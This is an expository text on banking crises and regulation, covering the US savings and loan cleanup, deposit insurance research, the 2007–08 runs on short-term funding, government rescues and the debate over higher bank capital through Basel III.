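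In August 1989 Congress abolished FSLIC and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to take over failed thrifts, repay their insured depositors and sell their assets. The corporation received $50 billion at first, and Congress had to provide more money three times. By mid-1995 the two agencies had closed or sold 1,043 thrifts with assets of $519 billion. About half of the thrifts that existed at the start of 1986 were gone, some through ordinary mergers.

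Estimates of the cost ranged from under $100 billion to $500 billion. Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, published by the FDIC in 2000, added up what each side had paid. The figures are in billions of dollars:

| | FSLIC closures, 1986–89 | Resolution Trust Corporation, 1989–95 | Indirect costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 41.0 | 75.6 | 7.3 | 123.8 |
| Thrift industry | 22.0 | 7.1 | – | 29.1 |
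| Total | 63.0 | 82.7 | 7.3 | 152.9 |

Taxpayers paid about $124 billion, or 81 percent of the total cost. The indirect costs were mostly tax breaks for companies that bought failed thrifts. The highest estimates were so large because they included 30 or 40 years of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut leave out the interest, reasoning that a house bought for $100,000 with a 30-year loan at 10 percent still costs $100,000, even though the payments add up to $315,925. Their method is right for comparing the cleanup with other public spending, but their count starts in 1986, so it omits the thrifts that failed between 1980 and 1985. The FDIC history's yearly figures for those failures add up to about $12 billion.

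The final bill was about six times the commission's estimate for closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983. Delay explains only part of the difference. Some of the thrifts that failed later were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist, and the commission simply assumed that the insolvent ones owed 10 percent more than their assets were worth. But the delay let owners with nothing left to lose expand their thrifts for several more years, and many of the worst loans date from that time.

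The lenient accounting also led to lawsuits against the government. The 1989 law required thrifts to phase out goodwill, which pushed a number of them into insolvency. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts with thrifts that had taken over failing ones on the promise of lenient accounting. By July 2000 courts had awarded the thrifts about $1 billion, nearly all of it to one California thrift, and more than a hundred cases had not yet gone to trial.

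### How much was insurance to blame?

Thrifts would have lost money on old mortgages even without deposit insurance, which did not cause the rise in interest rates. But uninsured savers would probably not have lent an insolvent thrift money to build shopping centers. The national commission called deposit insurance for risky institutions a "fundamental condition necessary for collapse" and concluded that raising the insurance limit to $100,000 made matters worse.

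The experience of mutual savings banks suggests that deposit insurance alone would not have done this much harm. These banks, which the FDIC insured, also held old mortgages and lost heavily when rates rose. The FDIC also let weak savings banks stay open with very little capital, but it restricted their growth and relied less on accounting that made them look healthier. The commission thought this was why the policy worked better for savings banks.

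Deposit insurance had also existed since 1934 without causing trouble on this scale. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributes the delay to legal limits on competition, which had made a bank's license valuable because it brought years of comfortable profits. Economists call the value of those future profits the charter value. Owners who would lose it if the bank failed had a reason to be careful, even though their depositors were insured.

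Merton's formula gives a rough estimate of how valuable the license must be to deter risk-taking. When the thin bank doubles its volatility from 5 to 10 percent, its shareholders gain 1.50 from the guarantee, but its chance of failing within the year rises from about 16 to 32 percent. If failure also means losing the license, the extra risk benefits shareholders only if the license is worth less than about 9.

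Keeley's working paper tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 1970 and 1986. As competition increased, charter values fell, and the banks then took more risk with their assets and reduced their capital. Charter values dropped sharply in the 1970s, when money market funds and other rivals were taking customers from banks. Inflation, oil prices and much else also changed in those years, so the timing alone proves little. The evidence is stronger because Keeley could also compare banks with one another. The argument also applies to thrifts, whose protected profits disappeared along with the caps on interest rates.

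### Evidence from other countries

More than 100 countries had deposit insurance by 2016. Comparing them is difficult because countries often adopt insurance during a crisis, which can make insurance look like the cause. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and tried to correct for this by using neighboring countries' adoption of insurance to predict each country's own. They found that explicit insurance made a banking crisis more likely. The method is imperfect because neighbors also share recessions and currency crises.

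The coverage limit also mattered. Countries that insured deposits up to four times income per person were five times as likely to have a crisis as countries with a limit below income per person. The US limit of $100,000 in 1980 was about eight times income per person, while the International Monetary Fund recommends one or two times.

Anginer and Demirgüç-Kunt (2024) review dozens of studies, some of them their own, in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*. After Bolivia introduced deposit insurance, its banks were more likely to make risky loans, and they did not have to pay higher rates for the extra risk. German savings banks cut off credit to their riskiest customers after a lawsuit ended their state guarantees in 2001. After the US limit rose to $250,000 in 2008, the banks that gained the most insured deposits moved further into commercial real estate. These studies are more persuasive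 than cross-country comparisons because each follows the same banks before and after a change that the banks did not choose.

Calomiris and Chen (2022) measured how generous deposit insurance was in many countries as it spread around the world. More generous insurance led banks to put a larger share of their assets into loans, but the evidence on whether it made crises more frequent or more severe was inconclusive. The finding on crises is weaker than the 2002 result, which suggests that the effect of insurance on how banks use their money is better established than its effect on crises.

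Other studies find that insurance helps once a crisis has begun. Angkinand (2009) examined 47 banking crises in 35 countries between 1970 and 2003 and found that countries with high coverage lost less output. When Denmark reduced its coverage, deposits above the new limit fell by half. Insurance can also reduce risk if it replaces vaguer government protection. Banks in European Union countries took less risk after those countries introduced explicit schemes, which Gropp and Vesala (2004) attribute to governments making clear which creditors they would not protect.

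Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014) looked for both the harm and the benefit of deposit insurance in the same banks. In ordinary years, banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier, and their banking systems were less stable. During the 2008 crisis, banks in those countries were safer. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, but the result could have been different over a period with a longer crisis. The case for insurance also rests partly on the runs it prevents, which cannot be counted in any of these studies.

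Anginer and Demirgüç-Kunt conclude that the design of deposit insurance and the quality of supervision both matter. They argue that insurance should cover small savers but leave large depositors and bondholders exposed to losses, so that someone outside the government has a reason to watch the bank. But large creditors know that governments often protect them in a crisis, whatever the rules say.

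### The 1991 reforms

The thrift crisis embarrassed regulators and Congress, and by 1991 commercial bank failures had also emptied the FDIC's fund. Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which took away much of the discretion regulators had used to delay action against troubled institutions.

The act sorted banks into five groups according to their capital, with stricter rules for each lower group. A bank whose capital falls below about 4 percent of assets must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. The thin bank would reach that point after a loss of just over 1. The act also requires regulators to close a bank when its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets. If the accounts are accurate, the bank then still has enough to repay all its depositors. Under these rules, a thrift with almost no capital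 could not have doubled in size.

Banks' accounts are often inaccurate, though. *The Fair Value of the Federal Deposit Insurance Guarantee* (Ruud 2007), a Congressional Budget Office paper, found, using FDIC data, that large banks that failed in 1992 and 1993 owed on average 9 percent more than their assets were worth when regulators closed them. Most of these banks failed before the new closure rule took effect in December 1992, but their losses show how much a rule based on reported capital can miss.

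A 1991 law required the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. Before then, the FDIC usually sold failed banks whole, which protected uninsured depositors as well as insured ones. In 1984 it openly guaranteed all the depositors and general creditors of Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks. The 1991 law allows an exception if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or the financial system. The Treasury secretary must approve the exception, on the recommendation of two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's. Large uninsured creditors therefore still had some reason to expect a rescue.

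Finally, the act told the FDIC to charge riskier banks higher premiums. Only four countries charged premiums based on risk in 1997, but 55 did by 2016. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* finds that in a fair system most banks should pay little and a small minority much more. By 2023 the FDIC charged between 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100, according to Acker and Jacewitz's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*. The top rate would just cover the cost of the thin bank's guarantee at 5 percent volatility, but only about a fifth of it at 10 percent.

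Premiums also depend on how risky banks look when the insurer sets them. Examiners' ratings and capital ratios reflect past risks better than future ones, and a bank can take on new risks after the insurer has set its rate. Premiums based on each bank separately leave out the extra cost when many fail at once, so they do nothing to discourage banks from all taking the same risks.

Ruud used option pricing and 2004 data to estimate that a fair price for all federal deposit insurance was about $4 billion for five years, or $800 million a year. Banks had recently been paying about $100 million a year. Even the higher figure was based on a period when banks reported plenty of capital and few were failing. In July 2008 the failure of a single mortgage lender, IndyMac, cost the FDIC more than twice the five-year estimate.

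## The runs of 2007 and 2008 on uninsured short-term funding

IndyMac took deposits from households, and the FDIC insured most of them. The larger firms that got into trouble in 2007 and 2008 relied more on other financial firms, which lent to them for days or weeks at a time in amounts far above any insurance limit. These lenders could run by declining to renew their loans. More capital would have given them less reason to run, but international rules let banks fund the assets that looked safest with almost no capital.

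### The Basel rules and risk weights

In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from twelve rich countries, agreed on the first international capital standard. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set five risk weights, from 0 to 100 percent. By the end of 1992, international banks needed capital of at least 8 percent of their weighted assets. Half of that minimum had to be "core" capital, meaning equity and published reserves. The rest could include hidden reserves and some long-term debt.

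| Asset | Weight | Capital needed per 100 | Of which core | Assets per 1 of core capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business loan | 100% | 8 | 4 | 25 |
| Home mortgage (1988) | 50% | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| Home mortgage (2004) | 35% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Top-rated mortgage security (2004) | 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 125 |
| Rich country's government bond | 0% | 0 | 0 | no limit |

The thin bank's 5 of capital could therefore support 312 of top-rated mortgage securities. A fall of 1.6 percent in their value would wipe out that capital.

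The Basel Committee preferred risk weights to a leverage ratio partly because a leverage ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets. It acknowledged that the weights were broad-brush judgments. They mainly covered the risk that borrowers would not repay. The Committee let each country decide whether to cover the interest-rate risk on government bonds, although that kind of risk had just ruined the American thrifts.

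The second version of the rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *The First Pillar* in June 2004, let banks use credit ratings to set the weights. A bank could sell 100 of mortgages to a shell company, which paid for them by selling securities in layers. Investors in the bottom layer took the first losses, so rating agencies gave the top layer their highest ratings. Securities rated AA− or better got a weight of 20 percent, and US regulators had adopted a similar weight in November 2001. If the top layer came to 94, a bank that bought it needed only 1.5 of capital, compared with 4 for the mortgages under the 1988 rules. The lower requirement was reasonable if the bottom layer was thick enough and the ratings were right. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

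Banks could also keep such securities off their balance sheets. A bank would set up a shell company that bought them with money raised by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that the company had to renew every few weeks. The bank promised to lend to the company if investors stopped buying the paper. Under the 1988 rules, a promise that lasted less than a year required no capital. The 2004 rules raised the requirement to 0.32 of capital for every 100 of top-rated securities, but left it at zero if the company could draw on the promise only when the whole market broke down. Most countries had barely begun to apply the 2004 rules when the market did break down.

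American commercial banks also had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, but most European banks and the American investment banks did not. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England (2012) found that, among about 100 of the world's largest banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 helped predict which would fail or need a rescue, but the risk-weighted ratio did not. This evidence comes from only one crisis, but individual cases are consistent with it. A few days before it failed, Lehman Brothers reported core capital of about 11 percent of its risk-weighted assets, nearly three times the minimum.

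### Repurchase agreements

A company or fund with $100 million to keep safe for a week gets little from deposit insurance. It can instead lend the money through a repurchase agreement, or repo. The borrower sells the lender a security and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, for slightly more. Gorton and Metrick (2010) give the example of a bank that sells a bond worth $100 for $80 and agrees to buy it back for $88. The interest rate is 10 percent, because the bank pays $8 on a loan of $80. The margin, or haircut, is 20 percent, because the loan is $20 less than the bond's value. If the bank does not pay, the lender keeps the bond.

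Before the crisis, margins on many securities were close to zero. Suppose a dealer owns securities worth 100 and the margin is 2 percent, so it borrows 98 and puts in 2 of its own money. If lenders raise the margin to 20 percent, they will renew only 80 of the loan. The dealer has to find 18 overnight, nine times what it put in, just as a bank would if depositors withdrew 18.

If nobody will lend it the 18, the dealer must sell securities. At a 20 percent margin, its own 2 can support only 10 of securities, so it has to sell 90. If the sales push prices down by 2 percent, it loses 1.8 on what it sells and 0.2 on what it keeps, which wipes out its own money. Lower prices give other lenders a reason to raise their margins.

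Even lenders who held collateral had reason to run. Many of them were money market funds, which could not easily keep a long-term mortgage bond if the borrower failed and would have had to sell it in a falling market, so it was simpler to stop lending. Diamond and Dybvig's reasoning about depositors also applies here, since each lender does better to leave if it expects the others to.

### Commercial paper and Northern Rock, 2007

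On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Investors in asset-backed commercial paper, mostly money market funds and other institutions, began to wonder which assets backed their own holdings. About $1.2 trillion of the paper was outstanding in the United States, and that amount fell by roughly $350 billion by the end of the year. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2013) found that about a third of the programs issuing the paper suffered a run within weeks.

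The banks had to honor their promises. Sachsen LB, a German regional bank, needed a €17 billion credit line from other public banks to support its shell companies. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found that outside investors in the paper lost very little and the sponsoring banks bore nearly all the losses. The shell companies had therefore reduced the banks' capital requirements without reducing their risk.

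Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, had about £113 billion of assets in June 2007, and ordinary savers funded less than a quarter of them. The bank raised most of the rest by borrowing in financial markets and selling mortgage securities, and only about 2 percent came from its ordinary shareholders. That month British supervisors allowed the bank to use its own risk model under the 2004 rules. The model lowered its capital requirement so much that in July the bank announced a 30 percent increase in its dividend.

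In August 2007 Northern Rock could no longer fund itself in the markets. On September 13 the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and the next morning savers queued outside its branches. They had good reason to withdraw their money, because British deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits on September 17.

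Hyun Song Shin (2009) points out that professional lenders had left Northern Rock before its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. In the second half of 2007 the bank lost about £15 billion of market funding and £14 billion of savings, which the Bank of England replaced with about £28 billion of loans. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, 2008

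Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five big American investment banks. At the end of 2007 it had equity of $11.8 billion, about 3 percent of its assets, and borrowed up to $70 billion overnight. On Monday, March 10, 2008, it had about $18 billion of cash and easily sold securities. By Thursday evening it had $2 billion. Hedge funds had withdrawn their money from the firm, and repo lenders had refused to renew their loans, in some cases even against good collateral.

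That weekend JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns, and the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want. The Federal Reserve also began lending directly to investment banks for the first time since the 1930s.

Lehman Brothers was much larger, with assets of $639 billion. In September 2008 it announced a heavy loss, and its lenders and trading partners left or demanded more collateral. The US government could not find a buyer and did not lend, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Federal Reserve officials said the firm lacked enough good collateral for a loan large enough to save it. Laurence Ball (2018) examined its accounts and argued that it had plenty. As with the Knickerbocker Trust in 1907, nobody outside the firm had time to settle the question before it failed.

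### The run on money market funds

The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund with about $62 billion, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. Such funds promised a fixed value of $1 a share, but the rules let a fund keep that price only while its assets were worth at least 99.5 cents a share. The Lehman debt was about 1.3 percent of the fund's assets, so the fund could not write it off and keep the $1 price.

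When a money market fund's assets are worth less than $1 a share, investors who leave at $1 push the loss onto those who stay. Suppose a fund with 100 shares has assets worth $98.70. If investors redeem 50 shares at $1 each, $48.70 is left for the other 50, or about 97 cents a share. Within two days, investors asked for about $40 billion from the Reserve fund. On September 16 the fund announced a price of 97 cents a share, and it soon stopped repayments.

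Other funds held no Lehman debt but had made similar promises and had no equity. That week investors took about $300 billion, or 14 percent, out of the funds that lent to private companies. Most of these investors were institutions, and many moved their money into funds that held only government debt. The funds they left then stopped buying commercial paper, so industrial companies had trouble borrowing to meet payroll. The Treasury guaranteed existing balances in participating funds on September 19, and the Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' asset-backed paper.

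### How wide was the run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, argue that the panic was a run on the repo market. They collected prices for hundreds of securities and the margins dealers charged one another. The average margin on securities other than government debt rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 percent in late 2008, and dealers stopped accepting some securities at all. The trouble also spread to bonds with no link to housing, such as those backed by car loans and credit cards. The interest rates on these bonds moved closely with a measure of banks' fear of lending to one another. Gorton and Metrick conclude that the rise in margins and the fall in asset prices left the American banking system effectively insolvent.

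Margins matter only to the extent that firms borrow against the securities. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, measured the loans themselves, using reports from money market funds and from firms that invest the cash collateral they receive for lending out securities. Repo loans against privately issued asset-backed securities fell to almost nothing, as in a run, but the fall was only $182 billion. Their earlier figures put it at about 3 percent of all such securities, while asset-backed commercial paper shrank by $662 billion. Loans against government debt did not suffer a run.

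The losses were large for a few firms, however. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup lost about half of their repo funding against private collateral.

In *Repo Runs*, Copeland, Martin and Walker (2014) used confidential records of tri-party repo, in which a bank stands between lender and borrower and looks after the collateral. Margins and lending were surprisingly stable for most borrowers, but Lehman's funding fell sharply in September 2008. Copeland and colleagues suggest that lenders in this market, like depositors, keep lending on the usual terms until they suddenly stop, rather than raising margins step by step.

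These findings conflict less than they appear to. Gorton and Metrick's margins come from bilateral repo, where the two parties deal directly, and *Sizing Up Repo* has no data on that market. The tri-party records begin in July 2008, after the fall of Bear Stearns and four months after the Federal Reserve began lending to dealers, which probably reassured their other lenders. Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) replied to the critics in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, looking for evidence of the run in the collateral that dealers brought to the Federal Reserve's emergency programs.

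ICMA's *Was a run on repo the cause of the financial crisis* goes further and finds "fundamental flaws" in the setup of Gorton and Metrick's model. ICMA is a trade association whose members deal in repo, and it dislikes the minimum margin rules that the theory inspired. Still, the evidence on the amounts withdrawn does not support the claim that there was a run on repo as a whole. Lenders fled private collateral and a few weak dealers, and the largest measured withdrawal was from commercial paper.

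### What governments guaranteed and bought

Central banks lent heavily, and governments guaranteed debts, bought shares and took over firms. These were some of the largest measures:

| Date | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 7, 2008 | US takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee home mortgages | $191 billion paid in by 2018 |
| Sept 16, 2008 | Federal Reserve lends to the insurer AIG | $85 billion at first |
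| Sept 19, 2008 | US guarantees money market funds | over $3 trillion covered |
| Sept 30, 2008 | Ireland guarantees most debts of its banks | about €400 billion |
| From Oct 2008 | Britain buys shares in Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds | about £66 billion |
| From Oct 2008 | US buys shares in 707 banks | $205 billion |
| From Oct 2008 | FDIC guarantees new bank bonds | $346 billion at the peak |

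European Union governments' outstanding guarantees peaked at €835 billion in 2009 (Laeven and Valencia, *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited*, 2018).

The Irish guarantee covered liabilities worth about twice the country's yearly output. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, describe it as unlimited coverage of most liabilities of ten banks, so it protected professional bondholders as well as savers. The government issued it overnight, believing the banks were short of cash but solvent. In fact, they had lent enormous sums to property developers who could not repay. Because it had promised to cover the banks' debts, the government had to put about €64 billion of capital into them, and in late 2010 it needed loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund.

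### Gross support and final cost

People often quote the total of all these promises as the cost of the crisis, but a guarantee that nobody calls on costs the budget nothing, and a government can sell the shares it buys. Laeven and Valencia therefore count only the money that governments actually spent on rescuing banks, including guarantees they had to honor. They leave out emergency loans. To get the net cost, they subtract what governments later received in share sales, fees, dividends and interest. The figures are percentages of yearly output:

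| | Gross cost | Net cost | Rise in public debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 0.6 | 21.9 |
| United Kingdom | 8.8 | 3.8 | 27.0 |
| Ireland | 37.6 | 26.8 | 76.5 |
| Iceland | 37.6 | 3.3 | 67.9 |
| Switzerland | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The last column shows how far public debt over the crisis exceeded what forecasters had expected beforehand. This excess is far larger than the cost of the rescues because tax revenue fell and governments spent more to fight the recession. Some of that would have happened without a banking crisis, so the figure is an upper bound on the damage the banking crisis did to public finances.

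Ireland and Iceland spent the same share of output, but Iceland got most of it back. Iceland guaranteed domestic deposits and let foreign lenders to its three big banks take heavy losses. Its net cost would be even lower if Laeven and Valencia had counted the bank shares the government still owned in 2016, worth about 12 percent of output.

### Why a profitable rescue is still a subsidy

Switzerland made money on its rescue of UBS, and the US Treasury got back more than it had spent on bank shares. These profits do not mean that the banks paid a fair price. Suppose a state buys shares in a bank for 100, and the shares have a 75% chance of later being worth 110 and a 25% chance of being worth 40. Their average value is 92.5, so a private investor would not pay 100. The state will probably make a profit of 10, but it has still given the bank at least 7.5.

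In September 2008 the investor Warren Buffett put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs in return for a yearly dividend of 10 percent and the right to buy another $5 billion of shares at a fixed price. A month later the Treasury put in $10 billion for a yearly dividend of 5 percent and the right to buy $1.5 billion of shares. Goldman repaid the Treasury within a year, and the public made about $1.4 billion, but it would have made several times as much on Buffett's terms.

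A panel that Congress set up to oversee the rescue estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for shares and other claims worth $176 billion. Deborah Lucas (2019) estimated that all the American rescues together cost about $500 billion, or 3.5 percent of yearly output, based on what private investors would have charged to take the same risks. More than half of that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Her estimate is several times Laeven and Valencia's net figure of 0.6 percent, which measures the eventual cost. Lucas's is the better measure of what taxpayers gave away because it counts the risk they took. She found that the largest direct beneficiaries were the lenders to the rescued firms.

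### What the implicit guarantee was worth

The implicit guarantee lowers large banks' borrowing costs even in years when nobody rescues them. Rating agencies grade many banks twice, once on their own strength and once with expected government support. Ueda and Weder di Mauro (2013) used the gap between the two ratings to estimate that this support lowered big banks' borrowing costs by about 0.6 percentage points at the end of 2007 and 0.8 points at the end of 2009. A bank with $1 trillion of debt would save $6 billion a year at 0.6 points.

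Acharya, Anginer and Warburton compared the interest that American financial firms of different sizes paid on their bonds, after adjusting for risk. The largest firms paid about 0.3 percentage points less on average between 1990 and 2012, and more than 1 point less in 2009. Most of this gap probably existed because investors expected the government to rescue the largest firms. Large firms' bonds are also easier to trade, which lowers their interest rates even without a guarantee, but size made no such difference outside finance.

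The International Monetary Fund (2014) estimated the yearly subsidy to the largest banks in 2011 and 2012 at $15 billion to $70 billion in the United States, $20 billion to $110 billion in Britain and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area. The ranges are wide because different methods give different results, and nobody can observe what a bank would pay to borrow if nobody expected a rescue.

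Large banks' borrowing advantage also changes over time. The US Government Accountability Office (2014) ran 42 statistical models of bank bond prices. In all of them, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller banks of similar risk in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, larger banks paid more from 2011 to 2013. Investors may have believed that new laws would make them bear losses, or they may have stopped worrying about failures, in which case the implicit government guarantee would regain its value in the next panic.

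## The case for much higher capital requirements, 2009 to 2019

The rescues of 2008 persuaded most regulators that banks needed more equity, but did not settle how much. Bankers warned that equity was expensive and that higher requirements would make loans scarce. In November 2010 twenty academics, including Eugene Fama, William Sharpe and Charles Goodhart, replied in the *Financial Times* that banks could fund at least 15 percent of their total assets with equity at little or no cost to society. *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013) sets out the full argument behind the letter.

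### What equity costs a bank

Suppose both example banks earn 4 percent on their assets and pay 3 percent on their debt. The thin bank earns 4 and pays 2.85 in interest, which leaves 1.15 for shareholders who put in 5, a return of 23 percent. The thick bank pays 2.40 in interest, which leaves 1.60 for shareholders who put in 20, a return of 8 percent. Bankers often judge themselves by return on equity, which makes the thin bank look almost three times as good even though both banks own the same loans.

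| Return on assets | Return on equity, thin bank | Return on equity, thick bank |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 63% | 18% |
| 4% | 23% | 8% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2% | −17% | −2% |

The thin bank's shareholders do better in good years and much worse in bad ones. A loss of 5 wipes out their stake, while the thick bank's shareholders lose a quarter of theirs. Each unit invested in the thin bank carries four times the risk, so its shareholders want four times the premium over the interest rate on debt, 20 percentage points instead of 5. Both banks therefore pay 4 on 100 of funding. The thin bank pays 2.85 to lenders and 1.15 to shareholders, and the thick bank pays 2.40 and 1.60.

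The usual mistake is to assume that shareholders would also want a 23 percent return from the bank with more equity. Its funding would then cost 7 percent, with 2.40 points for debt and 4.60 for equity, and equity would look very expensive. Admati and colleagues found this assumption in both official and industry studies.

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller proved the general result in 1958. If there are no taxes or subsidies and investors price risk correctly, a firm's mix of debt and equity affects neither its total value nor its average cost of funding, because investors can undo the firm's choice. Someone with 5 in savings who wants the thin bank's 23 percent return can borrow 15 at 3 percent and buy all of the thick bank's shares for 20. The shares earn 1.60 and the loan costs 0.45, which leaves 1.15, or 23 percent of 5. Investors therefore don't have to pay extra for the thin bank's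 shares to get that return. The two investments are equivalent only if the investor can borrow as cheaply as a bank and, like a bank's shareholders, can lose no more than the 5 they put in.

### Taxes, guarantees and deposits

Banks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the disagreement is about how much that matters. One reason is that most countries let a company deduct interest from its taxable profit, but not what it earns for shareholders. The thick bank pays 0.45 less interest than the thin bank, so at the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent it loses tax relief worth about 0.09. To leave its shareholders equally well off, it has to earn about 0.12 more on its loans before tax. If borrowers paid all of that, a $300,000 loan would cost $360 more a year.

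Admati and colleagues call this a private cost, not a social one, because the government collects what the bank loses. They compare the tax rule to a subsidy for pollution. Brookings' *Higher Bank Capital Requirements Would Come at a Price* argues instead that much higher capital would have significant economic costs, which probably outweigh the benefits. Legislators are unlikely to rewrite the tax code to match a capital rule, so some borrowers would pay more, though not much more on these figures.

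Government guarantees also favor debt, and they are part of the reason lenders charge a bank with little equity no more interest than one with a lot. When a bank replaces debt with equity, it gives up some of this subsidy, shifting that value from its shareholders to the deposit insurer.

The argument for higher capital is hardest to make when it comes to deposits. People accept low interest on a checking account because they can pay bills with it and withdraw at any time. If a bank has to replace deposits with shares, those services shrink, and Modigliani and Miller's reasoning does not account for that loss. Skander Van den Heuvel (2008) estimated the loss at up to $1.8 billion a year in the United States for each percentage point of extra capital. Admati and colleagues reply that his model gives banks no other debt that shares could replace. In March 2010, domestic deposits funded 56 percent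 of US commercial banks' assets and equity 11 percent, so about a third came from other sources. Other debt had shrunk to about 10 percent by the end of 2025, so the reply is weaker now. A bank could still raise its capital ratio without giving up deposits, by selling new shares and buying securities with the proceeds.

Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz (2013) argued that deposits are so useful that a bank might do best with no other funding. Hellwig answered that their result requires the bank to hold only riskless assets. If the assets can lose value, equity keeps the deposits safe enough to use as money.

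Some economists defend heavy borrowing by banks with Calomiris and Kahn's argument that managers behave better when lenders can withdraw their money. Admati and colleagues accept that debt can have this effect but think it causes worse problems, because managers who work for shareholders gain from gambles whose losses would fall on lenders. They add that companies outside banking borrow far less and that nobody has shown them to be worse run.

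### Why shareholders resist

Admati and colleagues explain why banks don't choose to issue more equity, even if it costs so little. Suppose again that the thin bank's assets will be worth either 110 or 90, with equal odds, and that nobody has insured its debt. The bank can make one more loan of 5, which is certain to bring back 5.30, but only if its shareholders provide the money. If the other assets turn out to be worth 110, shareholders get the full 5.30. If they are worth 90, the bank has 95.30 and owes 95, so shareholders get only 0.30. On average they receive 2.80 for their 5, so they refuse to fund the loan even though it is certain to make a profit. Economists call this problem, which Stewart Myers described in 1977, debt overhang.

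Shareholders also lose if they put in the 5 to pay off debt. The bank then owes 90, which it can always repay, and the shares will be worth 20 or nothing, 10 on average. They were worth 7.50 before, so the shareholders pay 5 to gain 2.50. The other 2.50 goes to the lenders, whose claims are now safe, or to the insurer if the deposits are insured.

In *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (2018), Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues prove that shareholders object to paying down debt no matter how much the firm as a whole would gain. Suppose that failure would also destroy 8 of the bank's value through legal fees and lost customers. Paying off the 5 of debt prevents the failure and makes the bank worth 4 more on average, but the lenders gain 6.50 and the shareholders still lose 2.50.

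If the thin bank instead borrows another 5 on equal terms with its existing debt and pays the money out as a dividend, its shareholders gain 2.25 at the expense of the earlier lenders. Shareholders therefore add debt when business is good and won't reduce it when business is bad, so debt builds up over the years. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2016), Pfleiderer compares this to eating potato chips, where someone who can't stop at a few might be better off eating none.

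Lenders to ordinary companies protect themselves with contracts that limit further borrowing, but insured depositors have no reason to insist on such contracts. In *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, Admati and Hellwig therefore see capital rules as a useful commitment that stops a bank from borrowing more than is good for its own investors.

The thin bank could reach the thick bank's 20 percent in three ways:

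| | Assets | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin bank now | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Sell loans and repay debt | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Issue shares and repay debt | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Issue shares and buy more assets | 118.75 | 95 | 23.75 |

Of the ways a bank can raise its capital ratio, only selling loans reduces lending. Shareholders often prefer it because it needs no new money from them and can leave the remaining creditors with the worse assets. Admati and colleagues proposed that regulators ban dividends at all banks for a time and tell each bank how many shares to sell and when. Because every bank would be under the same orders, no bank's share sale would look like an admission of trouble. A solvent bank should always find buyers at some price, so a bank that finds none should probably close.

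### Basel III

The Basel Committee published its third set of rules in December 2010 and finished revising them in 2017. According to *Strengthened capital framework*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, the old minimum of 2 percent common equity came to only about 1 percent for an average international bank once the Committee tightened its definition. Common equity is shareholders' own money, without the hybrid securities that are part debt and had counted as capital before. The figures below are percentages of risk-weighted assets, except in the last row:

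| | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, minimum | 2 | 4.5 |
| Common equity, with the conservation buffer | – | 7 |
| Core ("Tier 1") capital, with the buffer | 4 | 8.5 |
| All capital, with the buffer | 8 | 10.5 |
| Countercyclical buffer | – | 0 to 2.5 |
| Extra for global systemically important banks | – | 1 to 3.5 |
| Leverage ratio, percent of total assets | – | 3 |

A bank may let its common equity drop below 7 percent, but it then has to limit dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Just under 7 percent, it can pay out at most 60 percent of its earnings, and below 5.125 percent it can pay out nothing. National authorities set the countercyclical buffer, raising it when lending grows dangerously fast and cutting it in a slump. Under the final rules, a bank that calculates its own risk weights, as Northern Rock did in 2007, can't bring its risk-weighted assets below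 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

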